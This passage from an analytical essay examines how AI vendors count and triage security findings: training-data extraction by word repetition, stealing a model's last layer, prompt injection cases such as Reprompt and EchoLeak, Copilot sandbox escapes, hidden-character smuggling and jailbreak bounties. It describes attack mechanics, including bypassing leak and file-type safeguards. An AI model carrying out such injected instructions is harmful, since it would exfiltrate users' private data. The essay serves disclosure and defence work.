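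The researchers spent $200 in fees and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them. Extrapolating from an open model, they estimated that a bigger budget could yield about a gigabyte of text.

In a further test, the chat model was given the start of each of the 1,000 longest passages it was already known to have memorised. It produced the next 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5% of cases. A related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, did so in 75%. Both had probably inherited the passages from the same underlying model, and the chat training had hidden them without removing them. This makes it difficult to say which product a record should name. OpenAI had never released the underlying model, so outsiders could only report what leaked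 through the products built on it.

The disclosure followed the usual pattern for software. Nasr noticed the strange behaviour on 11 July 2023, and the team recognised the output as training data on 31 July. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited the customary 90 days and published on 28 November. They also informed the developers of the public models in the study. As far as they knew, the repetition attack worked on no other production model they had tested, so they had only one vendor to notify about it and one embargo to observe.

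### The exploit and the memorisation behind it

In the post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers distinguish between patching their exploit and fixing the vulnerability. They explain that OpenAI could easily train the model to refuse endless repetition, or filter out prompts that ask for it. But the model would still have memorised its training data, and someone could extract it with a completely different prompt.

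The researchers also use a SQL analogy, comparing a filter for repeated words to a firewall that blocks one particular SQL command while the program behind it still builds its queries unsafely. In their analogy the model corresponds to the faulty program, whereas in NVIDIA's it corresponds to the database, which is not at fault. The researchers' analogy seems to fit memorisation better, because the developer chose the training data and how many times to train on it, and the customer who builds an application can change neither.

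The researchers name two underlying vulnerabilities: the model memorises text, and repetition can make it depart from its usual chat behaviour. The CVE rules could support counting these as one vulnerability or two. A developer could remove duplicates from the training data without changing how the model responds to repetition, or change that response without removing the duplicates, which suggests two. But repetition leaks nothing unless the model has memorised something, and the rules count conditions that depend on each other as one.

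*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, an article in The Decoder, describes a small test of the attack on GPT-3.5 after OpenAI's mitigation. The model still broke off into random text when accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud, but it only kept repeating the word when accessed through OpenAI's own interface. If both services ran the same weights, OpenAI had repaired its product without changing the model. However, the services may have run different versions, and the reporter could not confirm that the random text was training data.

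These results all concern a model from 2023. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke off in the same way when researchers used a filter-evasion technique, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept repeating. The researchers did not try to extract training data, which they considered prohibitively expensive. They cite an earlier test on Gemini 1.5 Pro in which 44% of outputs diverged, but only 0.35% of the tokens in the divergent text were verbatim training data. The trigger still worked on at least one 2025 model, but the 2025 experiment doesn't establish whether that model would leak private text.

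This also complicates NVIDIA's question about uniqueness, because the answer can change over time. In 2023 the behaviour seemed specific to one vendor's model, so an ID for that model would have looked reasonable. Two years later, researchers had produced the same behaviour in another company's model.

### Stealing part of a model through its interface

Vendors had an easier fix when researchers extracted part of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

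The attack relies on how a language model chooses its next token. The model first summarises the text so far in a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. The last layer, a table of weights *W*, converts this list into *l* scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while *h* is typically a few thousand. Because all the scores come from only *h* numbers, at most *h* sets of scores can be independent, and every further set is a combination of earlier ones. An attacker can therefore find *h* by collecting more than *h* complete sets and counting the independent ones. For an open model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped rising at 2,048. The attacker can also recover *W* from the same data, up to an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

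OpenAI's interface showed only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. To recover the complete set of scores, Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fifth token used as a reference, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

Finding the width of ada cost about $1, and recovering its last layer about $4. For one version of gpt-3.5-turbo, finding the width cost $800, and the researchers estimated recovering the whole last layer would cost $8,000. They had OpenAI's permission, withheld the width of the newer models at its request, and deleted the data they had extracted. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

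The vendors had several options that didn't involve retraining. Blocking queries that both adjust scores and return log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the adjustment feature would stop it, but some customers use that feature for legitimate purposes. Researchers also suggested changes to the model, such as padding the last layer so that it looks wider than it is.

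NVIDIA's argument works well here, because the narrow last layer is a mathematical feature of the models' design, while interface choices exposed it. A record could have named the interface and the date the vendor changed it. A vendor can withhold scores from most customers without much loss. Memorised text has no such convenient fix, because customers are paying for text and the vendor can't withhold it.

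### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft lists several of these behaviours as vulnerability types in its severity classification for AI systems, which its security staff use to assess reports about its own products. *Membership inference* means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Training data reconstruction* means recovering the record itself, and *model stealing* means inferring a model's architecture or weights. The severity depends on how sensitive the exposed information is:

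| Vulnerability type | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Model stealing | Critical | Important | Low |

The columns describe the data for the two attacks on training data, and the architecture or weights for model stealing. Two models that memorise the same amount can therefore get different ratings. Reconstructing a passage from a confidential customer file would be rated "Important", while reconstructing text from the open web would presumably be rated "Low", even if it included somebody's contact details. Much of what Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT would probably be rated "Low".

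Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* counts a leak through a model's answers as a vulnerability only if an attacker can infer the information with sufficient confidence or accuracy, but it gives no number for either. Extracting a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is out of scope. If someone copies the model's weights from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft uses its existing category for information disclosure, because the attacker didn't infer anything from the model's answers.

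Microsoft also includes poisoning, but rates its severity by who is affected. It is "Critical" if the model makes decisions about other users or shows them content directly, and "Low" if only the attacker sees the result. NVIDIA's exception for poisoned weights does not depend on who is affected.

The classification is a guide to triage and severity, so a behaviour on the list won't necessarily get a CVE ID, but it lets a researcher report a leak without first proving that the application is at fault. The ratings can be odd for partial leaks. Microsoft's definition of model stealing covers architecture as well as weights, so learning the width of a confidential model might count as "Critical". Yet Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences even from recovering the whole last layer.

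## When is prompt injection a vulnerability and when is it by design?

Before anyone can rate the severity of a prompt injection, the vendor has to accept that it is a vulnerability. In January 2026, Microsoft seemed to give conflicting answers in two cases involving prompt injection in its assistant Copilot. The security engineer John Russell said publicly that Microsoft had closed four of his reports because they did not qualify as vulnerabilities. About a week later, Microsoft patched Copilot against an attack called Reprompt.

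### Russell's four reports

The security blog TecnetOne lists Russell's four issues under three headings, combining direct and indirect prompt injection. Both kinds of injection got Copilot to reveal its system prompt. Russell also got around Copilot's block on certain file types by converting a forbidden file into base64, a standard way of writing any file as text, and submitting the result. Copilot could then rebuild the file and analyse it. Finally, Russell ran commands inside the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

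These could count as three issues or four, because direct and indirect injection have different attackers but led to the same leak here. This is a small example of the counting problem. The count matters less to a finder who sends everything in one submission, since Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays only the highest single award that a submission qualifies for.

Microsoft judged the reports against its published "bug bar", its severity criteria for triage. *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) had added Microsoft's criteria for online services to those for AI systems. In a statement quoted in Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), a Japanese account of reporting by BleepingComputer, the company said a report may be out of scope if it crosses no security boundary, affects only the finder's own environment, or reveals only low-privilege information.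 Microsoft did not match these reasons to individual issues, but they fit fairly easily. The commands stayed inside the isolated environment, the file went into Russell's own session, and the system prompt was presumably the low-privilege information.

OWASP's guidance supports Microsoft's position on the system prompt. According to TecnetOne, OWASP does not consider an exposed prompt a vulnerability in itself. The risk arises when the prompt contains sensitive data or when a product relies on it to enforce security. An attacker can often work out the prompt's rules anyway by watching how the assistant answers.

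Other researchers disagreed with Microsoft and with each other. One pointed to a Word document whose hidden instructions made Copilot behave erratically and crash. Some considered Russell's findings a known limitation of language models, which can't reliably tell instructions from data. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs, so the fault had to be in Microsoft's validation. Claude's behavior is decent evidence that Microsoft could block those inputs without a new kind of model, but much weaker evidence that Claude lacks the underlying weakness, because an attacker can reword a rejected input in endless ways.

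Mynavi News also reports an intermediate view that the issues are vulnerabilities caused by poor input validation, and that researchers shouldn't demand a separate fix for each example. On this view, the reportable unit is the missing check, and Russell's inputs are exploits of it.

### Reprompt

In *Reprompt*, Taler (2026) describes the attack of the same name, which he and his colleagues at the security company Varonis built against Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. A link to Copilot can contain a question, which Copilot runs when the page opens, as if the user had typed it. Other AI services offer the same feature. An attacker could put instructions into a genuine Microsoft link and send it to somebody. After one click, Copilot followed the instructions using the victim's logged-in session, even if the victim then closed the chat.

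Copilot had a safeguard that could remove sensitive data from a web address before requesting it, but it covered only the first request. When the researchers had Copilot make the same request twice, Copilot removed a secret phrase the first time but sent it the second time. The attacker's server could then reply with new instructions based on what Copilot had already revealed, such as the victim's location or the topic of a recent conversation. Someone who inspected only the original link couldn't tell what data the attacker would take.

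Varonis reported the attack on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft distributed a fix on 13 January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) mentions no evidence that criminals had used the attack. The attack did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The technical cause doesn't explain why Microsoft treated the two cases differently. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) traces Reprompt to the model's inability to separate a user's instructions from instructions in a request, which is also the usual explanation for Russell's injections. The feature that carried the attack also worked as Microsoft intended. But Reprompt sent a victim's personal data to somebody else's server when the victim had agreed only to open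 a link. It also got past a safeguard with an identifiable gap. Vendors' rules depend on these same differences, although they rarely list them together.

### Is anyone besides the attacker affected?

Microsoft's bounty terms exclude prompt injections with no "security impact on users other than the attacker". Microsoft used the same exclusion for a Microsoft 365 Copilot event in February and March 2026. The revision history of the Copilot terms lists the last change to the exclusions in September 2025, so Microsoft did not write this one in response to Russell. The terms cover payment, though, so an ineligible problem can still lead to a fix, and they say such issues "typically" earn no bounty.

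Google uses a similar test for jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues quote Google's explanation that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". Someone who tricks their own assistant into reading their own files gains nothing, so the test removes many reports that would waste an engineer's time.

The test works less well when the product has an operator as well as a user. Suppose a customer types instructions into a shop's assistant and gets it to approve a refund. The shop loses money, but no other user is affected, so a literal reading of Microsoft's wording would exclude the attack. If the shop had built the assistant with Microsoft's tools, the report could also be refused under the event's terms, which excluded insecurely designed agents that users create.

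Having a victim isn't always enough either. The Word document that crashed Copilot could disrupt a colleague's work, but Microsoft's terms also exclude denial-of-service attacks.

### Which boundary has the attack crossed?

A security boundary separates things with different permissions, such as one customer's data and another's. The vendor usually decides where that boundary is. For one of its coding agents, GitHub asks for evidence that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository (a project's store of code) or that its changes took effect without the required review. An agent that writes silly code because of a planted comment has done neither.

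Copilot's sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs code, is a boundary of this kind. Microsoft documents that the sandbox is temporary and contains any impact of the code. Running commands inside it is therefore roughly what Microsoft expects people to do, and Russell's commands would have mattered much more if they had escaped the sandbox.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious document led to a sandbox escape and gave the attacker a live channel into the victim's chat, through which the attacker could send prompts and read the answers. This attack had a victim and violated a boundary under almost any definition.

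However, Microsoft has sometimes acted on problems inside the sandbox. Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* describes how Eye Security found a way to run commands at the system level in Copilot's Python environment. Microsoft rated the issue as medium risk, patched it and paid no bounty. This does not contradict the decision on Russell's report, because gaining system-level rights is a bigger step than running an ordinary command. But it shows that Microsoft does not always leave a problem unfixed because it stayed in the sandbox.

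### What did the user agree to?

Microsoft's terms exclude vulnerabilities that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". One click on a genuine Microsoft link is neither extensive nor unlikely, and a user who clicks it hasn't agreed to everything the link makes Copilot do.

Some website operators have used the same gap for marketing. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a visitor clicked for a summary, the hidden prompt also instructed the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, in an attempt to bias future answers. Microsoft treats these as prompt injections, although the senders are ordinary businesses and the user clicks the button willingly.

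Hidden characters make consent even harder. In "ASCII smuggling", an attacker uses Unicode characters that a screen doesn't display but a model can read. Microsoft (2025) lists non-printing characters among the ways to hide an injection from the user. An attacker can also use them to hide stolen data in a model's output. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes a 2024 attack in which a malicious email got Copilot to read other emails and hide their contents in a link to the attacker's website. Microsoft patched the vulnerability without disclosing how, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024).

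Google has reportedly refused to treat hidden-character injection as a security bug. Its explanation for jailbreaks would not justify this in every case, since a third party can plant the characters in an email and affect the recipient's session. A better argument is that invisible text is only a delivery method, and a report must also show what the attacker gained. The 2024 Copilot attack, for example, demonstrated data theft. But the refusal is harder to defend as "by design" than a refusal to fix a jailbreak, because Google could strip most invisible characters before the model reads them, without solving prompt injection in general.

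Google has a separate reward channel for abuse risks, which it does not consider security bugs and describes as "often inherent to product features".

### Did the product promise protection?

Reprompt bypassed a safeguard against leaks. Engineers could describe the mistake precisely, because the safeguard checked the first request but not the second. The case resembles those covered by the CVE rules' exception for a specific vulnerability in the implementation of a detection or mitigation technique.

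Of the tests, this one most favours Russell's upload report. Copilot had a rule against certain files, and a simple conversion bypassed it. Microsoft's decision implies that a failed protection doesn't count if it affects only the finder, but whether it should count depends on what the protection is for. If the file rule only keeps users from confusing the assistant, closing the report seems reasonable. If it also protects Microsoft's own systems from dangerous files, Microsoft is at risk too. Microsoft's statement does not explain the rule's purpose.

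A vendor could exploit this test by promising as little as possible. That is one reason to also consider harm, which doesn't depend on how the documentation is worded.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues examined how common such exclusions are. They identified 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. They searched for each company's reporting policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 policy documents. Only 48 vendors explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

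Forty-six vendors were classed as "proactive" because they clarify how to report AI issues. Nine of these actively encourage reports, 29 add AI products or attacks to an ordinary policy, and eight send AI issues to a separate channel that offers no reward. Another 115 vendors were "silent" about AI. The remaining 103 were classed as "restrictive", a slightly misleading label because 96 had no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refused AI reports.

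The shares for particular issues rest on much smaller numbers:

| Issue | Times mentioned | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

At most 14 of the 264 vendors said anything explicit about prompt injection, so the 71% figure does not mean that 71% of AI vendors accept such reports. The paper's introduction also gives 17% for hallucination, apparently by dividing the one inclusion by the six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions.

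A company may fix AI vulnerabilities even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had such a policy but had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run arbitrary code. The policies also date from August 2025 or earlier, so some may be out of date. OpenAI, for example, now has a Safety Bug Bounty.

Vendors were most willing to accept issues defined by their effect. Of the 32 mentions of a violated security goal, such as access to another customer's data, 29 put the issue in scope. This supports the idea that vendors care more about what an attack achieves than whether it is a prompt injection. It would also explain why so many accept prompt injection but not jailbreaking, since an injection is more likely to have a victim.

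The vendors' stated reasons for exclusions support the same conclusion. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five cited poor reproducibility, and four cited low risk. Only two said they couldn't patch the issue. So the argument that prompt injection is unfixable, though prominent in public debate, seems to play a fairly small part in written policies.

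### The case for "by design"

Even so, the argument that prompt injection can't be fixed deserves to be taken seriously. It is based on a point David C made for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection.

If he is right, a report that Copilot followed instructions in a document mostly repeats a known fact about language models. Counting it as a vulnerability would give every product that reads outside text an entry that could never be closed, and customers would learn almost nothing from it. The obvious remedy, ignoring all instructions in documents, would make the product less useful, because a user who asks an assistant to deal with a colleague's email usually wants it to act on some of what the email says.

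This also helps explain why Microsoft's terms exclude categories of vulnerability for which the company is already investigating broad mitigations. Another example from a known category adds little if Microsoft is working on the whole category.

A case involving Copilot for Word supports the pessimistic view. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* describes hidden instructions that made Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the instructions into the finished file, which could then affect the next document. A researcher reported the attack to Microsoft in March 2026. *Hidden Prompt Can Make Microsoft Copilot Spread Through Word Docs* (McCann, 2026) reports that Microsoft added partial mitigations, but the broader class of attack still worked in late July. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* argues that every such guardrail "addresses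 a symptom, not the disease".

### Why an expected weakness can still be a vulnerability

Even if all of this is true, Reprompt could still be a vulnerability. In the CVE Program's terms, the model's failure to separate instructions from data would be a weakness, and a report would also have to show that an attacker can use it to do harm in a particular product. Programs written in C have been prone to buffer overflows for decades, and people still record new ones as vulnerabilities.

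Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a practical way to recognise such products. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains that prompt injection can leak sensitive data when an assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Outside communication is often the easiest of the three to remove. In one common attack, the injected text makes the assistant display an image from the attacker's server, with private data in the image's address. When the application loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker. Vendors have closed this route without first having to solve prompt injection. Microsoft was the first to address it after a report in 2023, and fixes for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT followed.

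Microsoft has also applied this reasoning to a group of Copilot attacks, explaining that the tools had not "failed" in a conventional sense. Yet one of the attacks, EchoLeak, has a CVE identifier (CVE-2025-32711) and a fix. Its finders told Fortune (2025) that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot retrieve sensitive internal files.

The National Cyber Security Centre's argument partly supports this reply. Developers who know that a model can't reliably resist planted instructions are responsible for deciding what private data and which tools to give it, and they have less excuse for combining them carelessly. A dispute over the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, raises the same question of how far "by design" excuses a product's maker.

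The reply doesn't justify every report. If a system prompt contains nothing sensitive and enforces nothing, leaking it gives an attacker little to exploit, and Microsoft was probably right to close that part of Russell's complaint. The reply also affects what a finder should write. A report that "Copilot's leak safeguard does not run on repeated requests" gives an engineer a specific fault to reproduce and repair, while "Copilot is open to prompt injection" describes a weakness that Microsoft already knows about and may not be able to fix.

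Repairing one vulnerability doesn't remove the weakness behind it, so further vulnerabilities are likely. Varonis later reported CoSnitch, another attack that began with a crafted Copilot link and sent the victim's data to the attacker. Microsoft patched the vulnerability as CVE-2026-24301 and rated its severity 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

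## When are two jailbreaks the same finding?

Reprompt and CoSnitch both began with a crafted Copilot link, and Microsoft patched each of them. Two jailbreaks are often harder to tell apart, because there may be no faulty line of code to compare. Suppose the researcher with 40 prompts has reported one, a story that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. The next day, a student sends the same vendor a different prompt. The triager, who sorts incoming reports, has to decide whether the student has found something new. The triager could compare the prompts' wording, their meanings, their techniques, the forbidden answers they produce or the repairs they need, and the decision may depend on which of these the triager chooses.

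### Same text

Comparing texts takes little effort, and two triagers will always agree on the result. A program computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each prompt and looks for matches, usually after tidying the text so that a stray blank line doesn't create a new finding. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious add-on instructions for AI agents, illustrates how little this removes. Of its 8,414 malicious records, 7,562 had distinct contents, and ignoring differences in line endings, trailing spaces and blank lines removed only 23 more, leaving 7,539. These records are not jailbreaks, but the same limitation applies, since changing one word produces a new text.

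A finder can get around a test that compares prompt text by replacing words with synonyms. The test can also wrongly merge two different findings, though less often. Suppose a vendor repairs a filter, and months later the old prompt works again because of a newly trained model. The text is identical but the cause is new, and a triager who closes the second report as a duplicate would miss that cause.

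Exact matching is still useful for discarding prompts copied from the internet. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI. They adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected vendors to have patched the widely circulated versions. In their view, the underlying mechanism carries over to a new prompt.

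### Similar meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A triager can embed the prompt in each report and treat two prompts as one finding if their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. This catches duplicates that only swap some words.

However, ordinary embeddings mostly capture the subject of a prompt. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) embedded plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak around them, and the resulting clusters matched the paper's own categories of cyberattack. This is useful for learning what people ask about, but it can mislead when comparing jailbreaks. If the student used the researcher's story to ask about malware, the report would look new, and if the student asked about the poison using a completely different trick, the report would look like a duplicate. A finder who knows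 this can make the same trick look new each time by changing the topic.

Some ways of grouping jailbreaks depend less on the subject of the request. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) groups them by the difference in meaning between the plain request and the complete prompt. Subtracting the request should leave mainly what the jailbreak added, so two prompts that use the same story, one about poison and one about malware, should end up close together.

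Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, tried grouping prompt injections by construction, meaning how the attacker built the text, regardless of what the attacker requests. They merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled thousands of them by construction. They then embedded the attack templates, instructing the embedding program to represent construction and not the request, and clustered the results without using the labels. After correcting for chance, the clusters' agreement with the labels was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. The same program did clearly worse without the instruction. This result is encouraging for mapping attacks, but the method is too unreliable to decide who gets a five-figure reward.

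### Eighteen findings or three

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of embedding. Suppose the researcher used each of her 3 techniques on 6 forbidden subjects and wrote two or three prompts for each combination, 40 in all. An embedding program gives these invented similarities:

| Pair of prompts | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same technique, same subject | 0.90 |
| Same technique, different subject | 0.70 |
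| Different technique, same subject | 0.60 |
| Different technique, different subject | 0.40 |

The triager links any two prompts whose similarity reaches the threshold and counts each linked group as one finding. A threshold of 0.80 links only prompts that share both technique and subject, which gives 18 findings. A threshold of 0.65 also links prompts that share only a technique, which gives 3 findings. At $1,000 per finding, the researcher earns $18,000 or $3,000 for the same 40 prompts.

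A threshold of 0.65 looks right here because it recovers the three techniques, but the triager knows this only because the techniques are given in the example. If the embedding program gave more weight to the subject, the two middle values might be swapped. The same threshold would then produce 6 findings, one for each subject, each mixing all three techniques.

Linking can also reduce the count when a researcher reports more prompts. Suppose she adds a forty-first prompt that combines two of her techniques and has a similarity of 0.70 to prompts of both kinds. At a threshold of 0.65, it joins two separate groups, so the count falls from 3 to 2 and she loses $1,000 for sending the vendor more information. A finder who wanted to protect her payout would withhold such hybrids, even though they may be her most effective attacks.

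### Same technique

A triager can instead ask what technique the prompt uses, regardless of its wording or subject. The student's story about malware would then be a duplicate, while a request for the poison in an unusual encoding would be new. This seems closest to what a finder contributes, but it requires some agreement on what the techniques are. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than 20 public datasets of prompt injections and found that none used a standard set of categories.

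Their own definition of sameness is unusually precise. They divide an injected text into six parts:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how legible it is to inspection
- the reason it gives the model to comply
- the situation or role it sets up
- the form it demands for the response

Two injections with the same request and the same delivery share a construction if they agree on all six. Read strictly, this definition would split many similar attacks into separate constructions. For example, a student who kept the researcher's story but demanded the answer in a different format would have a new construction. The definition was also made for prompt injection, and Damianakis and Psounis left out dedicated jailbreak collections, although many constructions occur in both prompt injections and jailbreaks.

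Jailbreaks are harder to tell apart when attackers combine techniques. Timm and colleagues call the individual techniques "primitives" and list 67 of them, including 23 core strategies that can deliver a request on their own. A combination is a "composite", and a composite with every detail filled in is a "variant", which is what they run. Even with restrictions on combinations, they could have built more than 100 million variants. If finders are paid per combination, they can add one primitive to an old jailbreak and report it as new.

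A triager can check for this by removing the student's addition and running the prompt again. If the old jailbreak works equally well without it, the student hasn't found much. Timm and colleagues did something similar in bulk, comparing the success rates of variants with and without each primitive. Some primitives made almost no difference, and some made the attack worse.

Counts of variants can be misleading for the same reason. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random variants and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it). They called a variant universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area of risk, such as chemical weapons. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random variants and 385 of the chosen ones were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 and 231 were, and on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none were. The red-teamer spread the 500 variants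 evenly over the core strategies but repeatedly used a small set of effective additions. So Grok 4.5 clearly has weak safeguards, but 385 overstates the number of separate ideas that defeat them.

The researchers allow for this when they estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. They measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of primitives they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any primitive that every candidate has. The effective number of distinct jailbreaks is then

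(Σ *w*ᵤ)² / Σ *w*ᵤ*w*ᵥ*ρ*ᵤᵥ,

where *ρ*ᵤᵥ is the overlap between jailbreaks *u* and *v*, and each weight *w* is the chance that a jailbreak would pass the attacker's tests. The lower sum runs over all pairs, including each jailbreak paired with itself.

Suppose there are ten jailbreaks with equal weights. If they share no primitives, the formula gives 100/10 = 10. If they all use the same primitives, it gives 100/100 = 1. If all ten share two primitives and each adds one of its own, any two overlap by 2/4 = 0.5, and the formula gives 100/55, or about 1.8. A slightly larger overlap lowers the result only slightly, so the count doesn't jump between 18 findings and 3. However, the formula treats a useless primitive like an essential one, and a bounty programme can't use a fractional count to decide whom to pay. It is better suited to comparing models than to judging the student's report.

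The results of 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, would benefit from a correction like this. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on three successive Anthropic models: 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last test ended early because Anthropic suspended access to the model. Hall doesn't explain how 0DIN separates one catalogue entry from another, so the drop from 91 to 11 could reflect dozens of separate improvements or a few that each stopped many related entries.

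In June 2026, Anthropic said no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's cyber capabilities. This doesn't contradict Hall's 11, since a jailbreak can work without being universal.

### Same forbidden result

The triager could also compare only what the model gave away. There is a reasonable argument for this, because once a chatbot has explained how to make the poison, the harm doesn't depend on which trick produced the explanation. But the triager would then tell the student who got the same recipe by a different method that the finding was a duplicate, and the vendor might block the first method and leave the second open. The test would also count one story that works on six subjects as six findings, so a finder could use one prompt with a long list of forbidden questions and send a report for each answer.

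Some bounty programmes avoid this by fixing the list of questions in advance and paying for a jailbreak that gets the model to answer all of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) used ten questions on biological and chemical safety. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten from a clean chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI had offered the same amounts two months earlier in its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

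The higher prize for a single prompt makes sense because an attacker can try that prompt on an eleventh question with some hope of success, whereas ten prompts that each answer one question may be useless for anything else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000 for a single prompt, but the prompt had to answer only five questions. OpenAI no longer listed a prize for using several prompts, though it might pay smaller amounts for partial success. Answering five questions is weaker evidence that a prompt works generally than answering ten, unless the five are harder or more varied.

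OpenAI also avoids most arguments about duplicates because only the first universal prompt wins the main prize. But a second researcher who finds a completely different universal prompt isn't promised a reward, even though OpenAI would presumably want to know about it.

### Anthropic's test of its classifiers

Anthropic has used the universal jailbreak as its unit in an experiment as well as in a bounty. The experiment tested its Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that run alongside a model and block harmful questions and answers. In the first test, Anthropic gave outside participants ten forbidden queries and let them use any technique on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by prototype classifiers. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none found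 a universal jailbreak.

A public test of a demonstration version with eight levels followed from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks.

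Such a strict unit makes the result easy to state but leaves out a lot of information. Zero universal jailbreaks could mean that the filters stopped almost everything, or that many people got nine answers out of ten. The four winning teams in the public test are hard to compare with the zero in the first test because the system, the questions and the number of participants differed. The winners also did not all produce the same kind of result, because teams could also earn money by using several narrow jailbreaks together.

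The meaning of "universal" varies. HackerOne describes it as consistently bypassing the defences with a single input. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes it as "a generalized technique" that works reliably whatever the question. A template that the attacker has to adjust for each question could meet Anthropic's definition but not HackerOne's.

Anthropic and HackerOne later ran another round on an updated version of the classifiers that Anthropic had not yet deployed, again looking for universal jailbreaks. The current programme is permanent and covers harmful biological questions that Anthropic shares only with accepted participants. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each novel, universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. An earlier round paid up to $15,000.

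Because Anthropic pays for each new jailbreak, not only the first, it has to decide which ones are new. The published terms don't define "novel". Participants also sign a confidentiality agreement that forbids them to disclose jailbreaks without permission, even after Anthropic has resolved them. That is sensible when the answers concern biological weapons, but a finder can't check her technique against earlier ones, so she learns whether it is novel when Anthropic decides whether to pay her.

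In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic says that its bounty and other testing revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that it has effective remedies for all of them. Here, too, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic is counting techniques or prompts. A small number of techniques would be a more serious problem than the same number of prompts.

### Same repair

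The triager can also wait until engineers have fixed the first jailbreak and then try the second. If the second no longer works, the two were one finding. This applies the CVE Program's test of independent fixability after the fact, using a fix the vendor has to make anyway.

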